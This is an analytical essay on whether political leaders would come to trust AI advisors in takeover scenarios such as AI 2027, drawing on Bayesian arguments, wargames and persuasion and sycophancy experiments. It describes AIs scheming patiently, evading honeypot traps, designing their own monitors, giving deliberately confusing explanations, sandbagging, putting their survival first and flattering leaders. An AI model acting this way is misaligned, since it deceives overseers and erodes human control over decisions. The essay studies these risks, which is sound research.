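Shulman says that even if AIs can give honest advice, people may need to do a lot of work before society can trust, verify and test claims that a particular AI is honest. If one advisor tells a president that he is losing control and another tells him that he is doing splendidly, he can't tell from the advice alone which of them is honest, and he will probably find the second more pleasant to listen to.

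The critic also tries to make the best case for gradual disempowerment, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 companies develop the most advanced AIs and hundreds more adapt and sell them. People who let AIs pursue worthless projects get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify this. They don't want to hear that humanity is losing out, so companies sell them AIs that play it down. The AIs are accurate wherever users can check them, and mislead mainly about the distant future. Some people still buy truthful AIs, but others dismiss their warnings as attacks. This seems quite plausible for the general public, but less so for Xi, who could order several teams to build him a truthful advisor. His subordinates might still mislead him about the results, as they do in Laine's scenario.

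A leader who believes the warning may still be unable to act on it. If one of the leaders in the invented example asks an honest AI what would be best for him, it has to tell him to defer. It can add that he and his rival would both do better by holding back, but he already knows that and can't achieve it without the rival's cooperation. Governments have had authoritative warnings about climate change for decades but have done less than those warnings called for. An honest advisor might also tell a president that his government needs radical reform, but refuse to help with some of it because its developers trained it to respect existing institutions.

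Leaders have less freedom than the objection assumes. A president who took the warning seriously and cut back on AI advice would face opposition from generals, officials and donors who relied on it, and might lose office to a challenger who promised to bring it back. A critic would answer that shareholders, board members and heads of government all want to keep their own power, and will vote and bargain to protect it. That works if they can tell they are losing power, but a president who wins elections and gets his laws passed may feel more powerful each year while understanding less and less of what he signs.

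The warning may also come too late, which weakens the critic's point about having time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control before they have given up their authority. Even for military systems, researchers don't yet have a formal definition of gradual disempowerment and can't say where the tipping points are. Without a good measure, an honest AI might tell a general only that it wasn't sure.

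The critic finds gradual disempowerment most distinctive when AIs are persistently a little misaligned, but doubts that the process could stay gradual in that case. By then, millions of superintelligent AIs would be working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed. If they were trying to help, they would probably fix the remaining faults. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. However, someone would still have to want the fix, and the critic concedes that developers might learn how to make AIs truthful and loyal to human interests and then choose not to. An AI company whose customers preferred flattery would have little commercial reason to make the fix.

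The two sides also mean different things by losing control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. Someone can lose it at one level and keep it at another, and people can lose it without any AI gaining it. By this definition, a president who wants shorter hospital waiting times and lets an AI choose the method has lost little control, as long as he can find out whether waiting times really fell and can change the goal. He loses much more if the AI also supplies the figures and tells him what to want next. Kulveit and colleagues worry that leaders will gradually move from the first situation to the second, while the critic thinks an honest advisor would point out that this was happening.

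A president with a perfectly honest advisor might already count as captured under the counterfactual test, since he would have accepted the opposite advice if the advisor had given it. He may also be better off than any president before him. But his good government now depends on the advisor staying honest through every update, and he may no longer be able to tell if an update has changed the advisor. Whoever controls the updates would have great power over him.

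As an extreme fallback, the critic suggests that if competition became too fierce, leaders could wait in a bunker while AIs competed for them, then take over whatever their AIs had won. This works only if the AIs hand everything back. Because the leaders could not force them to, they would have to be right about the AIs' aims before they went in.

The objection is therefore strong for a few people, provided that they can identify an honest advisor and make agreements with each other that hold. Most leaders are not in that position. The prime minister of a country with no leading AI company might get an honest warning in time and believe it, but she could do little to slow the competition between Washington and Beijing. If she alone gave up AI advice, her country would fall behind.

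## Do the scenarios' reasons for trust hold up?

In most of the stories, leaders come to trust their AI advisor as well as use it, for five reasons. The advisor is right about things they can check, so they trust it on things they can't. The AI itself supplies much of the evidence that it is reliable. People who find it useful every day grow attached to it. Each month without a disaster makes them more confident. Finally, leaders who refuse its help lose ground to rivals who accept it. Strictly, this rivalry is only a reason to act as if they trusted the AI, but it can have the same result.

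### Good advice on checkable matters

In *AI 2027*, most people in 2025 won't let an AI assistant buy things without asking them first, but over the next few years they come to allow small purchases as the assistants prove reliable. Their trust is reasonable, since a customer who gets the wrong pizza finds out the same evening and loses little. A president who signs a treaty on an AI's advice, however, may never learn what would have happened if he hadn't.

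A leader can infer something about an advisor's ability from a good track record. An AI that predicts Senate votes well probably also knows more than most people about how a foreign parliament will react, although its record would be less useful in a war or a financial crisis. A good record is much weaker evidence of honesty. Agent-3 is honest only about what its training could verify, so a leader who checks a hundred of its answers sees only the behaviour that training made honest.

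*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, borrows an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it and look after him. He can't see CVs or call references, so he relies on an interview or work trial he designs himself. Some applicants want to help him, some want to please him in the short term, and some want his money. All of them could pass a trial that an eight-year-old can judge. The analogy is too pessimistic about today's leaders, who have economists and generals to check an AI's work, but it would fit better if AIs became far more capable than those experts.

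Leaders can also make more of the advice checkable, for instance by asking what they should see within three months if it is right. OpenBrain's researchers can have Agent-3 evaluate the same plan twice with its memory wiped in between, once as OpenBrain's work and once as a competitor's. A minister could do the same with a bill, presenting it first as her own and then as the opposition's. That should expose an advisor that flatters her, but not one that opposes the bill because the bill would restrict AI, since that advisor would give the same slanted answer both times.

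### Evidence from the AI itself

Suppose researchers notice that an AI sometimes deceives them, retrain it, and then notice fewer deceptions. Karnofsky gives three possible explanations: the AI has become more honest, become better at deceiving, or learned when it is likely to get caught. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean while officials disqualified many of his competitors for doping. Investigators concluded only years later that he had doped throughout his career.

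The usual remedy is to have someone else check the work. In *AI 2027* this becomes too slow, because people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. OpenBrain therefore has weaker AIs check stronger ones. When its staff ask Agent-4 to explain its research, Agent-4 pretends the work is too complicated for humans and gives needlessly confusing explanations. By November 2027, Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it. A company in a hurry could easily let this happen, since each step saves time and none looks reckless on its own.

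This is less likely where outsiders can read the records. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) went through game transcripts from CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play Diplomacy and described as largely honest. They found betrayals that CICERO had planned in advance and that Meta's paper had not reported.

A scheming AI also has to keep the deception up. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), his co-author Lifland points out that the AIs must stop people from discovering how to evaluate an AI's aims. He thinks a superintelligence could probably manage this, but that having to do so might seriously constrain an AI only somewhat better than humans. It is therefore least plausible that an AI could win trust with false evidence early in a scenario, when it most needs that trust but is least able to fake the evidence.

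### Rivals and daily use

People who build AI admit that rivalry is hard to resist. A statement backed by the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and reprinted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building superintelligence, traces the race between countries to fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage.

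But this is pressure to build powerful AIs, and a country could build them while its president still made his own decisions. The pressure on him to take the AI's advice depends on how much such advice helps his rivals, which is hard to estimate for a head of government.

A minister could also have an AI search documents, check figures and draft letters, but not ask it which policy to choose, and still keep much of the speed. Aguirre recommends something similar for whole societies: powerful AI tools that don't combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. The scenarios mostly leave this option out. This limit might not last, though, because a minister who has an AI summarise forty reports is already letting it decide what she reads.

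Attachment is the weakest of the five reasons. In *AI 2027*, 10% of Americans consider an AI a close friend by July 2027, well before officials start spending hours a day with Agent-5. Park and colleagues warn that flattering AIs could lull people into gradually delegating more authority to them. But leaders ignore some old friends' political advice and dismiss close aides when it suits them.

Attachment matters more when someone proposes switching the advisor off. An official who would find the job miserable without the advisor will look for reasons to doubt the evidence against it, and in most of the scenarios that evidence is easy to doubt.

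### Months without disaster

If an advisor does nothing that looks like scheming for a year, a leader should be somewhat reassured, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the amount. Suppose a president starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that her advisor is scheming. For simplicity, suppose also that an honest advisor never does anything that looks like scheming, while a schemer has a 10% chance of doing so each month.

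Imagine 1,000 presidents in her position, 200 with schemers and 800 with honest advisors. A schemer has a 90% chance of getting through one month cleanly, and a chance of 0.9¹², or about 28%, of getting through twelve. After a year, about 56 of the 200 schemers still have clean records, as do all 800 honest advisors. So 56 of the 856 presidents whose advisors have clean records are relying on a schemer, or about 7%. In general form, the calculation is:

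P(schemer | clean) = P(schemer) × P(clean | schemer) ÷ P(clean)

The vertical bar means "given", and P(clean) is the overall chance of a clean record across both sorts of advisor. Here P(clean) is 0.856, so the result is 0.2 × 0.28 ÷ 0.856, or about 0.07.

If schemers are patient and each has only a 1% chance of slipping in a given month, about 177 of the 200 get through the year. The chance that the president has a schemer is then 177 in 977, or about 18%. She would need more than ten years without a slip to bring it down to 7%.

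| Chance that a schemer slips each month | After 2 clean months | After 12 | After 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 1% | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The president doesn't know which row applies to her. If half of the possible schemers are careless and half are patient, a clean year leaves about a 13% chance that her advisor is scheming. Three in four of the remaining possible schemers are patient, because the clean year mostly rules out the careless ones, whom she was likely to catch anyway.

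Honest advisors also make mistakes that look suspicious. If an honest advisor has a 5% chance of making one each month and a patient schemer has a 1% chance, a year without any should raise the president's estimate of the probability that the advisor is scheming from 20% to 29%. The researchers in "Take-off" who become uneasy because their AIs behave too perfectly may therefore be reasoning soundly.

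Even a fall to 7% might not justify giving the advisor more power. If the president entrusts it with ten times as much over the year, her expected loss from a schemer more than triples, because the chance that it is a schemer has fallen by much less than a factor of ten.

All these figures concern an advisor that people can still remove. Karnofsky points out that it is hard to know how someone will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen them without it, which he calls the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's king gives his kingdom to two daughters who flatter him while he is deciding, and they show their contempt once he has stepped down. Watching them for another year first would have taught him little, since they had every reason to behave well until then.

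Karnofsky also gives a modern example. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to turn on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. He guesses that regulators were able to detect the cheating because they could test cars on the road and understand the device used. Nobody can safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see what it does, and its inner workings are much harder to understand than an engine's.

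Testers can instead stage a false chance to misbehave. OpenBrain's researchers might tell Agent-3 that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave, or have a supposed activist offer to free it. A scheming AI that believes this is much more likely to misbehave, so a month without misbehavior becomes much better evidence that the AI can be trusted. In *AI 2027*, however, the AIs are by then smart enough to guess that people might be using such traps. Agent-5 breaks rules only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out, which puts it close to the bottom row of the table. It is therefore a mistake, though an understandable one, for people to grow more confident each week in 2029.

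MIRI's *Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, adds that an AI can turn against people without having planned to from the start. As it gets smarter, it may work out something its developers would rather it hadn't, just as it might infer from hints that the Earth is round. An advisor could be sincerely harmless in its first year, then reach different conclusions about its aims after an upgrade in its third. The calculation counts that advisor among the 800 honest ones, so even 7% may be too low.

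### Suspicious leaders and competing advisors

The President in *AI 2027* is suspicious, as many readers would expect a politician to be, but this doesn't help him because he can rely only on what the company tells him about its AIs. Suspicion of other people can even help an AI advisor, since a president who thinks his ministers are leaking and plotting may prefer an assistant that seems to want nothing from him.

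A suspicious leader could check competing AI advisors against one another. Abram Demski, commenting under Kokotajlo's post, isn't sure that even hundreds of leading AI companies would be enough, since they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden expects that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned ones, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

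Another commenter thinks one of three misaligned AIs might do better by helping humanity defeat the other two, in return for perhaps 80% of the resources in space instead of a third. Thane Ruthenis answers that people couldn't enforce such a bargain, and that any tools the AI gave them for enforcing it would have hidden flaws. That seems right, but a leader could benefit from the AIs' rivalry without making a bargain. If one AI pointed to a hidden weakness in software that another had written, human engineers could check the code themselves. Competition is good at exposing lies of this sort, but it helps much less when two AIs disagree about what China will do in five years.

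### Slow institutions

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and challenge the pace that a story like *AI 2027* requires. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they expect AI's effects to unfold over decades and think existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish the invention of new methods from the products that use them, and both from diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. According to Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, adoption in safety-critical and other consequential areas lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and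 regulators limit how fast people adopt it.

This objection is strong when applied to weapons and factories. *AI 2027* partly allows for it, since procurement rules slow the Pentagon's use of OpenBrain's AIs in late 2026, and the drug regulator still approves new medicines very slowly in 2028. But in that same year, the generals rush Agent-5 into the armed forces and the arms industry.

The objection is weaker for advice. A defence ministry may need years to buy a missile, but the minister can ask an AI a question on her phone tonight, and her officials may never know. Keeping a human in charge doesn't rule out capture either, because a captured leader is still formally in charge. And if adoption takes decades, leaders will have more years without incident in which to grow confident in AI advice, while an AI that schemes patiently could still go unnoticed.

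*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes the inference that AI is a normal technology because its effects are gradual. It argues that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show they will stay that way. Slow institutions are therefore a serious problem for the dates in *AI 2027*, and for the month in which Agent-4 wins over more than a dozen governments, but hardly a problem for gradual disempowerment, which doesn't have to happen quickly.

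### AIs that defend leaders

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, grants most of the scenario for the sake of argument but disputes its last steps. He argues that people will have powerful AIs too and can use them for defence, including against persuasion. He wants individuals to have AIs that run on their own machines and are "explicitly loyal to them". A senator could ask such an AI to read Agent-5's memo and point out what the memo left out.

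Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He said a few academics or a minor company might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain could hold them back with regulation and distractions. He challenged Buterin to write his own version of *AI 2027* and predicted that Buterin would get stuck on who builds the defensive AIs, and when. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, joined in to ask where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

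Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagree about how far behind a defender can safely be. Kokotajlo fears that six months is too long. He would be more optimistic if several US companies were within three months of the lead, though at least one of them would still need an aligned AI. Davidson thinks six months is fine, because a takeover needs physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

Davidson's argument doesn't carry over to persuasion, since an advisor can work without factories. But an AI that protects a leader's judgement may not need to be as capable as the persuader, because finding a hole in an argument is often easier than constructing the argument. An AI that was a year behind could still check figures, list missing options and notice that every recommendation gave Agent-5 more power, though it would probably miss a subtle bias in a forecast.

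The leader also has to accept the defending AI. In the AI Futures Project's rival-AIs story, more than a dozen governments prefer Agent-4 to Elara-3, which is honest but American. Running an AI on their own machines would partly address their objection to an American one, if they could be sure of its aims.

Davidson also proposed a way to catch an AI that was holding back defensive technology. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising ideas and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant. He saw a similar problem with OpenAI, which in his view does little to prevent a concentration of power, yet nobody can build a consensus that this is sinister. Finnveden answered that OpenBrain's staff would have much more leverage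 over their AIs than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo granted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted Agent-5.

That concession limits Buterin's proposal, because his defences would work best for leaders who already distrusted the advisor enough to pay for them, and few leaders in the race ending distrust it that much.

### Whether the plots need superpersuasion

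*AI 2027* says it does not rely on superpersuasion, but the probabilities make officials' reliance on Agent-5 harder to explain without it. An official who put the chance of scheming at 20% when the memo leaked in October should still put it at about 17% in December, even if she expected a scheming AI to be careless. Yet in December she is talking to Agent-5 for hours a day. Perhaps she never took the warning seriously, false evidence of safety changed her mind, or she still worries but uses Agent-5 anyway.

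The last explanation requires the least persuasion, because fear of a rival can greatly reduce the need for superpersuasion. If she thinks America will lose to China without Agent-5, and that this would be a disaster, she may accept a 17% risk.

In 2028, Agent-5 warns generals about Chinese weapons, but the generals have their own spies and satellites. An ordinary lobbyist could exaggerate a real threat, but would struggle to invent one that survived their checks. Agent-5 may not have to invent much, because the arms race soon makes the weapons real.

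### What each story could do without

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each story depends on each reason for trust. "Helps" means the capture would probably still happen without that reason, but more slowly or less completely.

| Story | Good advice on checkable matters | Evidence from the AI itself | Rivals | Attachment | Quiet months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Needs | Needs | Needs | Can drop | Can drop |
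| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: DeepCent-2 | Helps | Needs | Needs | Can drop | Can drop |
| The chief executive's takeover | Needs | Needs | Helps | Can drop | Can drop |
| Rival AIs: Agent-4 abroad | Needs | Helps | Needs | Can drop | Can drop |
| "Take-off", ending with hidden aims | Needs | Needs | Can drop | Can drop | Helps |
| Gradual disempowerment | Needs | Can drop | Needs | Helps | Can drop |

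The race ending would still work without the charming avatars or the growing confidence of 2029, which comes after the robots and weapons are in place. But without the fear of China, two members of the Committee might well have voted the other way in October 2027. The race also explains DeepCent-2's position, because it left China's leaders no time to start again.

The chief executive could probably succeed without rivalry between politicians, though it makes them turn to Agent-5 sooner. He does need the rigged tests, because the other company heads would expose him without them. Agent-4's foreign hosts need less convincing that it is safe, since they already distrust the US more, but they need to see crime fall.

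The scenario in "Take-off" could happen with a single AI company and no arms race, because two years of being right would be enough to earn leaders' trust. Its AIs need to pass their safety tests only in the ending where they have something to hide. In gradual disempowerment the AIs have nothing to hide, so a government could run every test honestly, get accurate results, and still lose control to an AI advisor that pressure from its rivals forced it to accept.

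## What games and experiments show about trust in AI advisors

Researchers can't stage an AI takeover to see whether leaders would come to trust an AI advisor, but they can have people play through a scenario as a game, or test one part of it in an experiment, such as whether an AI can change someone's mind. Although the games resemble the scenarios more closely, the experiments give better evidence.

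### The AI Futures Project's exercises

Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes one of the tabletop exercises based on *AI 2027*. A dozen people took part. One played the US President, another the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone who works on AI safety. A facilitator from the scenario's team ran the game. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace set out in the scenario.

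Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to decide its values. He got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity, though it wasn't evil. He admits that a real superintelligence would probably have come up with better plans.

This is a particular problem for persuasion. Adler can announce that his AI has a brilliant argument for the President, but he can't produce an argument better than any human could, so either the person playing the President or the facilitator has to decide how convincing it is. If the facilitator gives the AI a 70% chance of winning over the President at each of three independent attempts, it will succeed in about 97% of games. With a 30% chance at each attempt, it will succeed in about 66%. The share of games in which the AI captures the President would therefore partly reflect what the facilitator already believed.

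No such count seems to be public, even for the exercises that informed *AI 2027*. Players' and organisers' accounts of the games are mostly anecdotes.

The anecdote most relevant to advisors comes from a game called "Optimal China", in which China's government was worried and competent but the AIs won easily. In an earlier game, much like Plan A, the US government had been the worried and competent one, and humans won easily after it led an international pause. In "Optimal China", China had little to offer an American government that didn't mind the risk of takeover, and the game started only about nine months before superintelligence.

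One player concluded that an AI could take over by persuasion quite early, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. Past a certain point, everyone who mattered needed an AI advisor to keep up, and the AIs exploited every conflict between the humans. They could also persuade people to rewrite the rules the AIs followed, so an AI that always obeyed its rules could become dangerous without breaking any of them. The American companies' safety tests missed the problem because they looked mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway.

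This closely resembles the race ending, in which officials who refuse to use Agent-5 lose influence. But the game's designers also wrote the race ending, so the resemblance is weak support for that ending. The same player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

In other games, the AIs behaved differently from Agent-4. In one, all the AIs were misaligned, and they refused to build more capable successors because they didn't expect to be able to control them. The people playing these AIs came to the same conclusion as Gatlen, who raised this objection to the race ending. In another, the Trump administration had taken over the AI companies, and the American AI would not help build better AIs until people it trusted were in charge. A player in that game thought this was unrealistic because the AI had started with an optimistic mix of values.

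In a third game, the American AI had good aims but kept underperforming on purpose. The other players, who didn't know its aims, were horrified because they took this as evidence of scheming. The AI's player later explained that he was trying to ensure a smooth transition. Suspicious leaders could make the same mistake about a real advisor, and might replace it with a more obliging one that was actually misaligned.

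The exercises may also have influenced what *AI 2027* leaves out. A reader asked why Agent-4 does so little to save itself in the slowdown ending, when it could slant its advice towards the people who want to keep it running. One of the scenario's authors called this the best objection the team had received. He replied that this had not happened in the games, but allowed that the players might have lacked imagination. Slanted advice is easy to overlook in a game because players announce their important moves, whereas a real advisor could influence a decision through many small choices of emphasis.

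### Games for officials and experts

*Intelligence Rising*, a game from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, lets decision-makers test their assumptions about how AI will develop. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed it, and its five versions include an online role-play and an educational board game. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), players typically form four teams representing governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, and its designers have tried and failed to make it much shorter.

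Drawing on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe AI races as destabilising and international cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe. Axios reports that players who fall behind tend to resort to military action. These accounts support the scenarios' claim that rivalry drives leaders to take risks. The games provide much less evidence about advisors, because the typical game has no AI team and so no player whose job is to win the leaders' trust.

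The research institute RAND has also run many games for people with experience of government. One report in its *Infinite Potential* series covers 26 games about losing control of AI, played between June 2025 and February 2026. Another covers 26 games about economic and social disruption, which typically had ten to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players included former government officials, business leaders and AI policy experts. They repeatedly worried that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture political processes. RAND recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced AIs themselves, an ability the President in *AI 2027* lacks, instead of relying on what the companies report.

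In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, players act as a committee of the National Security Council and must recommend a response to the President after rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack. RAND has run it four times. The scenario tests how people advise a president about a hostile AI, whereas the takeover scenarios mostly concern a helpful AI that advises the president on other matters.

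A CIA project comes closer to the situation of an official with an AI advisor. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes research on how people and conversational AI work together, conducted by the agency's digital innovation directorate and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. Snow Globe began as software for written wargames in which language models can play any role. Researchers could use a system like this to record each suggestion from an AI and whether an officer followed it, which is hard for a facilitator to do at a busy table.

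Games are good at revealing moves and misunderstandings that a lone writer would miss. Former officials can also point out which powers or information they would lack in a crisis. But players know the game is about dangerous AI, so they are probably more suspicious than they would be at work. They may also take more risks, because they can't lose a real election or war. The most important limit is that an afternoon is too short to develop the trust that builds over months. A player who hands authority to the AI in the fourth hour may just be acting out what they think a president would do.

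### Persuading strangers

The strongest evidence on whether AIs can out-argue people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated to politics.

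The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, including a top prize of £1,000 for every group except the ordinary participants. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them for an average of eight hours. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion, compared with the control group | How much further AI moved it |
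|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions before returning for another round. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but they weren't measurably more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

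The AI normally replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words. When the researchers slowed it to about 50 words per reply, each taking a minute and a half, it lost its lead over the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at the debaters' pace. Among both humans and AIs, the persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. Accuracy mattered much less, and participants largely could not tell which claims were false.

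These results fit ordinary lobbying, which the race ending says is all Agent-5 needs, better than they fit superpersuasion. The AI won mainly by supplying more material than a person could type. Agent-5 works at 100 times human speed, so it would have the same advantage over anyone who had to answer it on the spot.

However, the experiment blocked pasting, so even a well-prepared debater had to compose each message live. By contrast, a finance ministry's human advisors can give the minister a ten-page brief that took a month to write. The minister will also hear from colleagues who disagree, while each participant heard only one side. The AI might still win under these conditions, but the experiments didn't test this.

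Ministers may also know more about policy than the average participant. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew relatively little). But a president has to decide on many subjects he knows little about.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with the control group, while the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. This shows that the AI could affect what people did as well as what they said. But someone may give away 21 pence without much thought, and a general would presumably think longer about whether to let an AI control weapons.

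Most of the AI's effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate follow-up, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations.

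One conversation is therefore unlikely to capture a leader. But Agent-5 talks to officials for hours every day and could renew the effect long before it wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, so an AI's advantage might not hold against someone the listener already trusts. A president's chief of staff may have known him for twenty years, but an AI that has advised him for a year is no longer a stranger.

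The AI also failed to persuade many participants, which the average obscures. Among participants who began by opposing a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. That is a large effect for a short chat, but about half the opponents remained unconvinced. In the AI Futures Project's rival-AIs scenario, Agent-4 expects to gain access to hundreds of powerful and easily manipulated people. The experiments make it plausible that it would persuade some of them, but it would also have to deal with those who refused and warned their colleagues.

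Hackenburg and colleagues note that if rival leaders all use AIs to make their case, influence could move to the companies that supply those AIs. A company could decide which positions its AI would agree to argue for. The chief executive in Kastner's scenario secretly does something similar by having Agent-5 write better speeches for his allies.

### Following advice

Leaders can also follow an advisor's recommendation because they assume it knows best, even when its arguments haven't persuaded them. Researchers use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice and miss its mistakes.

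*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's, and some got help from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too suspicious of it. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

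Many politicians probably belong in the middle group. They use chatbots and have seen impressive demonstrations, but few have studied how AIs fail. The result suggests that a short briefing on AI could even make a minister more dependent, if it removed her suspicion without teaching her what to check. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes had no military consequences.

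Experienced officials may be less willing than laypeople to take an AI's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, a 2019 paper, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked people to make a numerical estimate, showed them advice and let them revise their answer. Laypeople gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People who worked in US national security gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

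This counts against the idea that an AI would quickly win over the Cabinet. But a one-off experiment can't show whether officials who made worse forecasts would lose influence to rivals who took the advice, as the holdouts do in the race ending.

People can also lose confidence in an advisor quickly. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. They were more forgiving of the human. An AI advisor that embarrassed a president in its first month might therefore struggle to regain the president's trust. The scenarios mostly avoid this problem because their AIs make few mistakes that leaders can see, but a real system would probably make many before it became that good.

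In 2023, Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported on an experiment with algorithmic advice in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge deciding whether to release defendants until trial received an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases, chosen at random. The assessments made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because the judge had real power, was making real decisions, and was free to ignore the advice.

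But the algorithm produced only scores and a recommendation. It couldn't answer the judge's questions or explain why a particular defendant was an exception. A conversational AI could do both, which might make its advice harder to ignore, and the persuasion experiments suggest that making many claims persuades people. Even so, Landes, Francis and Everett reported in 2026 that people defer to AI's moral advice, but not blindly.

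### Agreeable advisors

In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 agrees with its users on politics, and Agent-5 is charming. Experiments suggest that agreeing with users makes them trust an AI more, at least in some circumstances.

Myra Cheng and colleagues tested the effects of sycophantic AI on about 1,600 people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, a preprint from October 2025. In one of their two experiments, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI that either took their side or didn't. The people whose AI agreed with them became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

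A head of government who has fallen out with a minister is in much the same position. An AI that told him he was right could earn his trust and also leave him with one fewer colleague to ask for a second opinion. The AI wouldn't need to plan this, because a company that trained it on users' ratings could get the same result by accident, since users would rate agreeable answers more highly.

Flattery can also backfire. In a 2025 experiment with 224 people, *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied how friendly an AI was and whether it adapted its views to the user's. Adapting its views made a friendly AI seem less authentic and reduced people's trust in it, but made a less friendly AI seem more genuine and increased their trust. Agent-5 might therefore do better without the charismatic avatar. Politicians are used to flattery and might be more impressed by a dry advisor that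 rarely praised them but usually came round to their view.

These experiments show more about how an AI could become popular with a leader than about how it could steer him. A sycophantic AI follows its user, but to capture a president, an AI advisor must at some point recommend something he didn't already want, and he must accept the recommendation because he has come to trust the advisor. An experiment could measure this by having an AI agree with people for several weeks and then disagree with them about something important. If they turned against it, as people often do with friends who stop agreeing with them, sycophancy would be a poor way for an AI with its own aims to gain power. Sycophancy could still do a lot of damage by confirming a leader's mistakes.

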